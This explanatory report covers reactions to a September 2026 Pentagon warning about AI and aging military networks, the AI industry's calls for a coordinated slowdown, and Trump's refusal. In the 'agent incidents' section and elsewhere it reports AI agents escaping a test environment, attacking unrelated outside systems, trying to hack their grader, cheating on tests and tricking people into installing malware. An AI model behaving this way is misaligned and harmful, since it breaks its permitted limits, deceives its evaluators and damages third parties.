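# Reactions to the Pentagon's September 2026 warning about AI and its aging networks

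## The Pentagon warning and the order of events

On 10 September 2026, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, the US Army officer who defends the Pentagon's computer networks, told a conference in Washington that the military had put off maintaining those networks for three decades and that artificial intelligence had made the neglect more dangerous. Two trade outlets covered the speech, and the Washington Post brought it to a wide audience on 17 September.

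AI was also in the news during the week in between. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for the industry to slow down, and President Donald Trump refused because he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. Stanton's warning was about software that nobody had updated and operators who lacked training. Neither of the outlets that covered his speech reported him taking a position on how fast AI companies should work. Several reports of his warning mentioned all of these events within a few paragraphs, which could give readers the false impression that the executives had backed the general and the president had dismissed him.

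### Stanton's two posts

Stanton directs the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which builds and runs much of the military's communications infrastructure. He also commands the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command, which protects that infrastructure from intruders. In *On Defense of the Department of Defense Information Network*, a written statement to a Senate subcommittee, Stanton (2025) explained that DISA does its work under the department's chief information officer. The command, which then had a different name, defends the network on behalf of US Cyber Command, the military's headquarters for operations in cyberspace. He argued that one person should hold both jobs because nobody can defend a network without knowing in detail how it works and who depends on it.

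Forty-five organizations each own part of the network, according to Stanton's statement, and it includes SIPRNet, which carries information classified as secret. Stanton can order all forty-five to install an update, but they may not all have the people and equipment to do it properly. Much of what he has said in public since 2025 concerns this problem. In GovCIO Media's *DOD Can No Longer Assume Superiority in Digital Warfare, Officials Warn*, he says that the command's promotion to its present rank "didn't translate into a whole bunch of resources."

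### The speech

Stanton spoke at the annual Billington CyberSecurity Summit. The fuller account is DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'*, by Drew F. Lawrence. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, ran a shorter one.

He mainly compared the networks to tanks, aircraft and ships. Everyone in the military understands what it means for a tank to be ready, he said, but for three decades the department had not thought of its networks and data as a weapon system, so it had "postponed and deferred" their upkeep. He said operators could no longer put off installing fixes or moving to a new version of an operating system when one came out.

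The two outlets quote the key sentence with different endings. DefenseScoop quotes it as saying the military defers maintenance "to our potential peril," while MeriTalk's version ends "to our detriment." A detriment is harm already done, while a potential peril may never happen. The Post evidently quoted "potential peril" too, since retellings of its story use those words. Stanton does not describe an actual break-in in either account.

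Two terms help explain why he linked maintenance to AI. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that an attacker can use. When the software's maker learns of one, it usually writes a *patch*, an update that removes the flaw. Every owner of the software then has to install the patch, and until they do, their machines stay open to an attack that anyone can read about.

Large organizations never install every patch at once. They fix the most severe flaws first and let the rest wait. "We used to, in cybersecurity, focus on critical vulnerabilities," Stanton said. With AI, he said, an attacker can take flaws that look insignificant and "chain them together in a meaningful way," which means combining them into one serious attack.

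In an invented example, a base has a website for booking training rooms. Its error page shows staff usernames, and its login form lets visitors guess passwords without limit. Every night, the server runs any program that a user has saved in a certain folder, with full administrator rights. An inspector who looked at each flaw separately might let all three wait, because usernames are hardly secret, guessing passwords is slow without them, and only trusted staff can reach the folder. But an attacker could read the usernames off the error page, guess one person's password, log in and leave a program in the folder. By morning the attacker would control the server. Fixing any one of the flaws would prevent this attack.

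Finding such a route takes more patience than brilliance. A network with 100 minor flaws has 161,700 possible combinations of three, nearly all of them useless, and no human team will try them all. An *AI agent*, meaning an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction, can try far more of them. A backlog of small unpatched flaws was a tolerable risk when attackers were people with limited time. AI agents make it a greater risk, even if nothing on the network has changed.

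The Internet Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, made the same point more bluntly. It said that chaining by frontier models, the most capable current AI models, "kills the risk-tiering logic" behind how organizations manage vulnerabilities, and that "periodic scanning is dead." The group was advocating for an executive order and new security standards in the annual defense bill, but its reasoning holds up. If severity scores rate each flaw alone, they will miss harm that comes only from combining flaws.

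Stanton said that "static defenses will not work" and that the military has to automate, but he would not let anyone release an agent onto his network without understanding what it was doing. For example, an agent might change a network setting for sound security reasons and cut off communications for an infantryman under fire with a software-defined radio. He suggested trying such changes first on a digital twin, a software copy of the real network. He also wanted operators to go "back to the range" periodically, as soldiers do with rifles, to show that they could still do the job.

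He returned to the problem in November, still in both posts. *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization* (Harper, 2026) quotes him calling AI an "accelerant poured onto everything for which we are responsible." He argued that the department must automate changes to its networks to keep up with attackers, but cannot do so safely while the networks differ so much that nobody can predict what a given change will do. By that account, the department has to standardize its networks before it can use AI defense at any scale. That work is slow, so his "no more" sounds more like the start of a long program than an announcement.

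Very little of this was new in September. Stanton had already called the network a "critical weapon system" in his Senate statement of May 2025. *Paul Stanton Calls for Standardized Joint Force Networks* (Jamison, 2026), published ten days before the Billington speech, reports that he asked the military to treat network operations as warfighting rather than office IT. The role of AI in his argument did change. The 2025 statement mentions it once, as a tool for defenders. By June 2026, according to AFCEA's *DISA Director Calls for Industry Partnerships as Frontier AI Reshapes Warfighting*, he was saying that frontier models were "changing the operating environment." His complaint about upkeep therefore came from his job, and he was making it well before the public alarm about AI in the second week of September.

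### The factor of ten

Stanton's speech also included a figure that had changed by the end of the week. DefenseScoop reports him as saying that the number of zero-day vulnerabilities had multiplied "by a factor of ten," and quotes him as adding, "that's what we're up against currently." A *zero-day* is a vulnerability for which no fix exists when attackers or researchers find it. The name refers to the zero days the software's maker has had to write a patch.

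A week later, four outlets retelling the same Post story gave the tenfold figure several meanings. Raw Story's *Top cyber general warns of Pentagon 'peril' as tech vulnerability spikes* (2026) says AI has caused a "tenfold" spike in vulnerabilities "across the Pentagon's aging computer networks." i24NEWS's *30 Years of Neglect* (2026) says the Pentagon's cybersecurity agency "has predicted" a tenfold increase. *Yapay zekanın ilerlemesiyle Pentagon'un eskiyen dijital altyapısının ulusal güvenlik riski oluşturduğu iddiası*, from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reports Stanton as saying that a tenfold rise in security flaws has been "seen," but doesn't specify whose networks are affected. In *На Западе заявили, что Пентагон годами откладывал обновление компьютерных сетей*, for the Russian state outlet Vesti, Мамаев (2026) writes that the Pentagon has encountered a tenfold growth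 in vulnerabilities because of AI.

Stanton's words rule out the i24NEWS version. "Currently" is not a forecast.

They do not support Raw Story's version either, though the evidence here is less direct because "zero day vulnerabilities" is Lawrence's paraphrase, not part of the quotation. The quotation does not place the flaws inside the Pentagon, and "what we're up against" is how a commander talks about an outside threat. A zero-day is also normally a flaw in a product, shared by everyone who runs it, and Stanton's Senate statement describes the military's network as an "amalgamation of industry products and commercial capabilities." If researchers and attackers are finding ten times as many unknown flaws in commercial software, the Pentagon faces ten times as many, and so does every bank and hospital that uses the same products. That is probably how the remark came to be reported as a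 count of the Pentagon's own flaws.

None of these reports contains a count of the vulnerabilities on Pentagon machines before and after AI, though Raw Story's wording implies that someone made one and found ten times more. The wording also gets the mechanism slightly wrong, because AI finds flaws that were already in old software rather than adding new ones.

Even on the better reading, the figure is imprecise. Neither DefenseScoop nor any of the retellings gives a starting date or a source for the count, or says whether it includes flaws that defenders found and reported as well as those that attackers used. MeriTalk omits the figure. Stanton himself described it as "a changed order of magnitude," so it is safest to treat it as a commander's impression of scale.

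The factor of ten also fits poorly with the rest of his argument. No patch exists yet for a zero-day, so a perfectly maintained network is as exposed to a new one as a neglected network. Once the maker publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw, but only networks that have not installed the patch are still vulnerable. More zero-days also mean more patches to install later, so an organization that is already behind falls further behind. Maintenance shortens the period of exposure, but until a patch exists, a network needs other defenses, such as internal barriers that stop an intruder from moving beyond the first machine.

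### What the Post story added

The Post story was out by 6:42 a.m. Washington time on 17 September, when Raw Story had a summary online. To judge from Raw Story, Anadolu and i24NEWS, the Post started from the speech and added comments from outside defense and cybersecurity experts, findings by government auditors, and the Army's plan to build its own AI defenders. It also attributed the neglect to the Pentagon's preference for spending on advanced weapons.

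Raw Story attributes this last point to Stanton. It may be his, but neither DefenseScoop nor MeriTalk reports him saying it, and Raw Story also reports a similar complaint from one of the outside experts, Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations. The explanation is plausible either way, but it is a different kind of claim coming from the general responsible for the networks than from a think tank.

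Other details changed in the retelling. Stanton said that the military had deferred maintenance for three decades; Raw Story wrote that the systems "have gone without major upgrades for nearly 30 years." His Senate statement makes that hard to believe. In 2025 DISA was installing new traffic inspection at ten of the military's gateways to the internet, and it had already deployed Thunderdome, a "zero trust" system, which keeps checking users and devices after they are inside the network. Such projects can go ahead while thousands of ordinary machines wait for patches, which is closer to what Stanton described. Raw Story and i24NEWS also said he led an Army command. He is an Army officer, but his command covers the whole department, and the Army has a separate cyber command. Anadolu reported both of his posts correctly.

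The Post seems to have kept the two debates separate. In a passage that Anadolu quotes, it reports that cybersecurity experts consider the weakness of the Pentagon's networks an urgent threat, and a more serious concern than the existential risks then being debated in Washington. Raw Story keeps this contrast, but the shorter summaries mostly leave it out.

### Who was answering whom

The argument about slowing down began separately from the Pentagon warning, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September, two days before Stanton spoke (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Forlini (2026) reports in Fortune that Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by the afternoon of the 10th. Stanton's speech about deferred maintenance was unlikely to draw as much attention.

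On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the essay and how quickly Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with it. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Trump responded the next day at his golf course in Ireland, when journalists asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face more regulation. By the 16th, the Associated Press was covering the practical difficulties in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), published by ABC News.

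| Date (September 2026) | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 9 | Anthropic discloses a fourth cybersecurity incident involving its own AI; news outlets cover Coxon's resignation | DefenseScoop; PBS |
| Thursday 10 | Stanton gives his warning at the Billington summit | DefenseScoop; MeriTalk |
| Saturday 12 | Amodei calls for a slowdown; Altman and Musk agree | Berkowitz |
| Sunday 13 | Trump says the United States leads China in AI and that he wants to keep it that way | The Times of Israel |
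| Wednesday 16 | The Associated Press examines how a slowdown might work | ABC News |
| Wednesday 16 | CBS News reports on AI and attacks on US forces | CBS News |
| Thursday 17 | The Post publishes its story on Stanton's warning; other outlets retell it the same day | Raw Story; i24NEWS; Anadolu Ajansı |

Everything above the last row came before the Post story, so none of it can be a reply to that story. What the executives and Trump said suggests that they weren't answering the speech either, though they could have been, since it came two days before Amodei's essay. Berkowitz reports that the essay warns of swarms of AI agents taking over the internet, and the article mentions neither Stanton nor military networks. Trump was responding to a question about the industry.

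The summaries of 17 September blur the order of events, mostly through how they arrange statements rather than through factual errors. i24NEWS quotes Stanton, then writes that executives and lawmakers "have expressed similar concerns," naming Amodei, Altman and Musk, and then that Trump "dismissed these concerns" and called the fears a "hoax." Because "these concerns" includes Stanton's, the president appears to be dismissing his own general's warning about the military's networks, though nothing in the reporting shows that he had commented on it. Anadolu is more careful, and correctly says only that Stanton's remarks came after Coxon's resignation. But it also ends its story about old networks with a separate argument, giving the executives' appeal and then Trump and Vice President JD Vance insisting that AI work go on at full speed. On any official response to the warning itself, Raw Story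 notes only that the Pentagon did not respond to a request for comment.

The two debates share one piece of evidence. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a confined test environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Amodei cited the incident as a reason to slow down. Stanton, when Harper asked him about it in November, called it "eye-opening" and said that it "100% reinforced the approach" the Pentagon was already taking. He added that for his purposes it made no difference whether an AI system attacked on someone's orders or by accident, since the same defenses have to keep it out.

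## The calls to slow AI development

Anthropic had been asking for something like the executives' 12 September appeal since June, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a related statement in July. Jacob Coxon's resignation brought these requests to a mass audience. The executives wanted a *coordinated slowdown*, an agreement among leading AI developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. Others had asked for less, or had not said exactly what they wanted.

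### From June to early September

On 4 June Anthropic proposed in a blog post that the leading companies find a coordinated way to pause advanced development. It wrote that "it would be good for the world to have the option" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic promised to study the problem and help build the systems a credible pause would need, but did not say how. OpenAI had argued for a different approach the day before. By late July its chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

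The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on 28 July, six weeks before Coxon resigned. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to do AI research. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time," but they did not ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. Some of the September coverage made the statement sound newer and stronger than it was. For example, Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026) wrote in the Wall Street Journal article *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* that more than 1,000 researchers had "recently" endorsed a coordinated slowdown.

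The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The day after the statement's release, Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text as companies. The total later reached 1,386. Some signers went further than the statement in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought the idea would work only internationally and warned that a bad version could make things worse.

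OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then took a stronger position. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." *Alignment* is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted the passage about scaling on 6 September. Pachocki published this before Coxon resigned, so Coxon's post cannot have started the industry's interest in slowing down.

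### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. On 8 September he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Stanciuc (2026) writes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

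The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to what a former Anthropic employee saw in three years "at the lab," but he spent most of that time at OpenAI. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He also told her that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he was worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." "Whistleblower" is a slightly misleading word for him, because he revealed no hidden wrongdoing in that interview. He objected to the companies racing at all, and he did not propose a particular policy.

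Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His figure is a personal estimate that he did not derive from a calculation, and it covers a longer period than Coxon's warning, which was about "the end of the decade." Still, Hubinger's public agreement makes it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled junior employee.

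### The agent incidents

Both Coxon and Amodei pointed to a series of incidents in which AI agents had left companies' test environments and broken into outside organizations' systems. In the most serious, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes many agents working as a group. They attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task, and they tried to hack into the grader evaluating their performance. Amodei's description of them as a "fanatically devoted collective" is overdramatic, but their behavior is worrying.

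The incident injured no one and did little economic damage, but Amodei wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Anthropic disclosed a fourth cybersecurity incident involving its own AI, DefenseScoop reported. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), dated 3 September, listed agents that had schemed to cheat on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. It called these behaviors "a warning shot to us all."

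Amodei wrote that a more capable group of agents with the same tendency to misbehave as those in the incidents could cause catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked machines under common control, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incidents show that agents sometimes attack things they should leave alone, but not how quickly the agents' ability will grow or how well defenders would respond.

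Cyber risk was central to Amodei's case, more so than to the others'. One of his two reasons for slowing down was a hacking incident, and the nearest disaster he described also involved hacking. The July statement mentions security only in general terms, though one signer, Meta's Dawn Song, wrote in her comment that AI agents could now find and exploit real software vulnerabilities. Coxon focused mainly on extinction and treated the cyber incidents as a sign of danger. Even if AI development slowed, the patches Stanton wanted would still need to be installed.

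### What the executives proposed

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. In *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, published in the New York Times on the 12th, Isaac (2026) reported that the essay had appeared that day. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, places it two days before Trump's Sunday remarks, which would be the 11th.

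The plan has three steps. In the first, every company that builds frontier models would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators, from groups such as the research organization METR, would check that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the access as permanent.

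The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress." Some of this could break competition law, so Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver, a government assurance that rivals could coordinate on safety without being prosecuted. The third step is for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible."

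Amodei wrote that pacing means companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders confirm that they have done so. It does not mean halting training. He set no end date, but he thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

| Proposal | Who would act | What would slow | For how long | Who would check |
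|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July | The US government, supporting an international effort | Nothing yet; the signers want tools for pacing automated AI development | No period given | No one named |
| Pachocki, quoted by Sloan on 6 September | Companies voluntarily; governments on international coordination | Scaling at maximum speed | Until shared safety standards exist | No one named in the quoted passage |
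| Amodei, 12 September | Frontier companies, then democratic governments, then other governments | The rate at which models become more capable | No fixed period; "an extra year or two" would help | Evaluators inside each company |

The most important gap is in the second step. Amodei did not say how anyone would measure the rate of progress or how high the limit should be. A limit on computing power would have different effects from a minimum interval between new models. The word "unchecked" also leaves some doubt about whether a company could continue at full speed if its evaluators were satisfied. Anthropic took only the inspection step on its own, and did not promise to slow down without others.

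The other executives said less. Isaac reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis, all used social media to endorse a slowdown. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, adds Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Endorsing a slower pace is easier than accepting a limit, and Altman went furthest by saying that OpenAI would match Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that he differed from Amodei on the law and that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. By then a group of consumers had sued the companies over the appeal.

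Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, sets out principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026) lists five in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. One is a speed limit meant to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still.

### Why the companies wanted to act together

The case for a coordinated slowdown begins with AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Amodei wrote that this was the main reason AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Safety research has not sped up to match, as Hubinger and Pachocki conceded about their own companies. If this continues, companies will have systems they can neither understand nor control.

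Slowing down helps only if someone can use the extra time. Amodei thought the 2023 proposals to pause AI would not have helped, because the models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, so he expected a delay to produce real knowledge.

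No company can slow down alone, a problem Axios compared to the *prisoner's dilemma* in game theory. To illustrate with made-up scores, suppose two AI companies can each slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 3 points, because the world is safer and neither falls behind. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it takes the market and gets 4, while the other gets 0. A company gains a point by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and get 1 point each, although both would have preferred 3.

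A promise to slow down does not solve the problem, because each company still gains a point by breaking it secretly. This is why the evaluators come first in Amodei's plan. Suppose a company caught cheating is penalized 2 points. Keeping the promise is then the better choice if the evaluators catch cheating more than half the time. But evaluators who can only look and report may not be able to impose that penalty, which makes it easier to see why Amodei wants governments to require the first step of every frontier company.

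David Sacks, an investor who has shaped much of the Trump administration's AI policy, rejected this reasoning. He wrote on 13 September that if the companies' unreleased models were frightening enough, he supported their decision to be responsible, but he told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." He was partly right, because a company can always hold back its own dangerous model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to one company, which could have contained them better without anyone's agreement. But holding back one model does not stop a rival from building a similar one. If the rival is three months behind, a company that stops alone delays that level of ability by about three months. Sacks's argument gives each company a good reason to do more by itself, but it does not show that separate decisions would be enough.

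### Whose interests a slowdown would serve

Sacks also said the appeal smacked of "regulatory capture," in which leading companies shape rules that hold back newer rivals. He added that the executives faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a related objection from a very different position. He agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, and he wanted regulation, but he opposed letting the industry police itself with Amodei in a leading role. He pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion market, and that it was ahead in the race, which gave it an obvious reason to favor a rule that slowed every company.

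The essay gives this objection some support. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage," which is what a critic would expect a market leader to want. He also mentioned that people had accused Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture before, but that does not answer the accusation.

A better answer is that people with less to gain have given the same warning. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares vested, and told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation. He kept shares in OpenAI, but accusing that company of gambling with human lives is unlikely to raise their price. Sacks's point about liability also partly undercuts his own argument, since a company has no reason to fear lawsuits over a devastating cyberattack unless its products might really enable one. The executives'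 interests are a strong reason not to let them write the rules, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the danger is real.

### The charge that Coxon acted with advocacy groups

Sacks and others in Silicon Valley said Coxon had coordinated his resignation with nonprofit groups that focus on existential risk and favor government controls. Romoser and colleagues report that Coxon has said he acted on his own.

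The charge is mostly about *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Forlini (2026) explains in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that many of its followers went to work at the leading AI companies, often on safety, because they believed AI could destroy humanity. In mid-September, administration officials began attacking the movement by name. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism."

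Goertzel (2026) gave a fuller version on 15 September in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. He argued that Coxon had belonged to this network before joining OpenAI and had timed his remarks with its support, though he thought Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt. Six weeks later, the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published a broader claim. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleged a premeditated effort by political committees, charities and advocacy groups to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

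These accusations are easy to confuse. Old ties to the movement would show that Coxon held his views before he worked at a lab, which would weaken the popular story of an ordinary programmer frightened by his own work. Help with publicity would explain part of his enormous audience. But he could have had both and still have decided on his own to resign. To refute his denial, Sacks would need something like messages showing that the groups had planned the resignation with him. The existence of a campaign for a slowdown, even a well-funded one, would not prove that Coxon was part of it.

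Coxon's loss of his Anthropic shares suggests that he was not after money, but it does not settle the matter either, since someone planning for maximum effect might also have given them up. The charge has little bearing on the executives' appeal, because Anthropic had made its proposal in June, and neither Pachocki's position nor Hubinger's estimate depends on who helped Coxon with a post.

### Rivals abroad

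A slowdown among American companies might let foreign ones catch up, which was also Trump's main reason for refusing. China's first reaction, by 14 September, was to call the proposal a "Cold War tactic," according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

Amodei's answer was to begin with the democracies and seek a wider agreement while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance." He also wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. That claim is hard to reconcile with a slowdown that China does not join, because the United States would lose some of its lead unless something else held China back. The United States could delay by at most the length of its lead before China caught up.

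Whether that is long enough depends on how much time alignment needs. Amodei thought a year or two would help greatly. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, argued on 1 December that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He therefore wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He wanted the United States to resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. The day before, Amodei had rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build AI first.

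## Trump's refusal to slow down

On Thursday 10 September, the day of Stanton's speech and two days before Amodei published his essay, reporters asked Trump as he left Dallas whether he worried that AI might cause human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said of such concerns, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026), a Bloomberg story. He didn't want to slow down because he worried that the United States might lose to China, which he said was about a year behind. Over the next two weeks he grew more scornful of the warnings but gave the same reason.

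### From Doonbeg to "hoax"

On Sunday 13 September, Trump was watching the Irish Open at his golf resort in Doonbeg when a reporter asked him about slowing AI development. He replied that the United States was ahead and said, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins," according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report. He blamed the warnings on "negative forces," which he did not identify, and said they were "bringing up things that won't happen."

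In the same remarks, Trump conceded, "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," but he named no particular rule. Other Republicans were a little more definite that weekend. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" and one big meeting with industry leaders. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, expected officials to meet that week about next steps. On Sunday evening, it was reasonable to expect the White House to reject a slowdown but accept some regulation.

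By Monday Trump had dropped the concession. In a series of posts on his platform, Truth Social, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," and that the country already had one. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) also quotes him as writing that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers," and that only China was happy about it.

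He called the danger a hoax twice that day. In one post he used the word for the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad." He also used it in a five-minute phone call to Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, who was appearing at a Los Angeles conference. Garekar quotes him as saying that robots "are not going to be taking over the world." ABC News describes the occasion as a podcast interview, with Trump on speakerphone. Both descriptions would be right if Huang was recording a podcast at the conference.

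Huang agreed with him that people were too alarmed, but Nvidia had plenty to lose from a slowdown. Its shares fell more than 3 percent that Monday as investors considered whether AI companies might need fewer data centers, according to the Fortune article *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026).

Trump made these remarks three days before the Post story that i24NEWS later linked to the word "hoax." He was talking about robots and the end of humanity, not about unpatched military computers.

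### Vance and Sacks

Vance was milder. Sunil (2026) writes in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* that Vance told reporters he didn't think Americans "should be scared of anything," but that the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it intelligently. He was suspicious because so many leading companies were "begging the government to regulate them," which he said felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse."

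The journalist Aaron Rupar quoted this remark in a post on 14 September (Rupar, 2026), so 凤凰网's *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese digest of American coverage, is at least a day late in dating it to the 15th.

Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, had replied to the executives on the 13th with his charge of regulatory capture. *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) quotes another of his posts, in which he wrote that the "easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for the companies "to agree not to build it." If he meant an agreement among rivals, that is close to what Amodei wanted, and Amodei thought the companies needed an antitrust waiver for that kind of arrangement.

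Trump also disagreed with Vance and Sacks about whom regulation would hurt. In his Monday posts, he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy." Vance and Sacks suspected that the companies wanted rules because they would gain from them. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Fortune that large labs would have an advantage over small rivals because they can afford the safety teams and lawyers that regulation requires.

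Rules could have either effect, depending on what they require. But if Trump was right about the bankruptcies, the executives were asking for something that would ruin them, which is a good reason to think they were sincerely worried.

### Where "full speed" came from

Anadolu reported on 17 September that Trump and Vance said AI work should continue "hız kesmeden," Turkish for "without slowing down." Anadolu put quotation marks around its statement that the two men did not find the companies' appeal sincere, but not around these words, so they are a paraphrase. The closest Trump came to them in the remarks quoted above, all from before that date, was saying he wanted to keep the American lead.

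The phrase "full speed ahead" may go back to the Washington Post. 凤凰网 summarizes a Post report of 13 September that placed Trump firmly on the side of "全力推进," or pushing ahead with full force, in the argument over the speed of AI. The Post's English was probably something like "full speed ahead," but the translation doesn't show the exact words. In either case, it was the Post's description of his position. Anadolu was summarizing a later Post story and could have picked up the idea there. The phrase appeared in a headline on 22 September, in Oliphant's (2026) *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*.

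Trump's own remarks closest to a refusal to slow down came after Anadolu's report. On 21 September he posted that he was "not going to stifle Growth" and would "only encourage AI," which Raw Story paraphrased as "hit the gas" in its headline, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). Five days later he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes," according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

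"Full speed" therefore fairly summarizes his attitude, although it is a poor quotation and leaves out a qualification. In his post of the 21st, Trump wrote, "We will be careful," and said that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to."

### No reply to Stanton

Trump does not answer Stanton in any of these reports. His quoted remarks, from 10 to 26 September, are about extinction, robots, regulation, data centers and China. He does not mention the Pentagon's networks or their upkeep, and no reporter is quoted asking him about them. The reports also contain no reply from the White House or the Pentagon, which had not responded when Raw Story summarized the Post story.

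The silence doesn't show that anyone disagreed with Stanton. He was the Pentagon official responsible for the networks, and presidents rarely answer conference speeches about maintenance. Nothing Trump said about China is a reason against installing patches, either, because a government can repair its own computers without slowing its AI companies.

### The election

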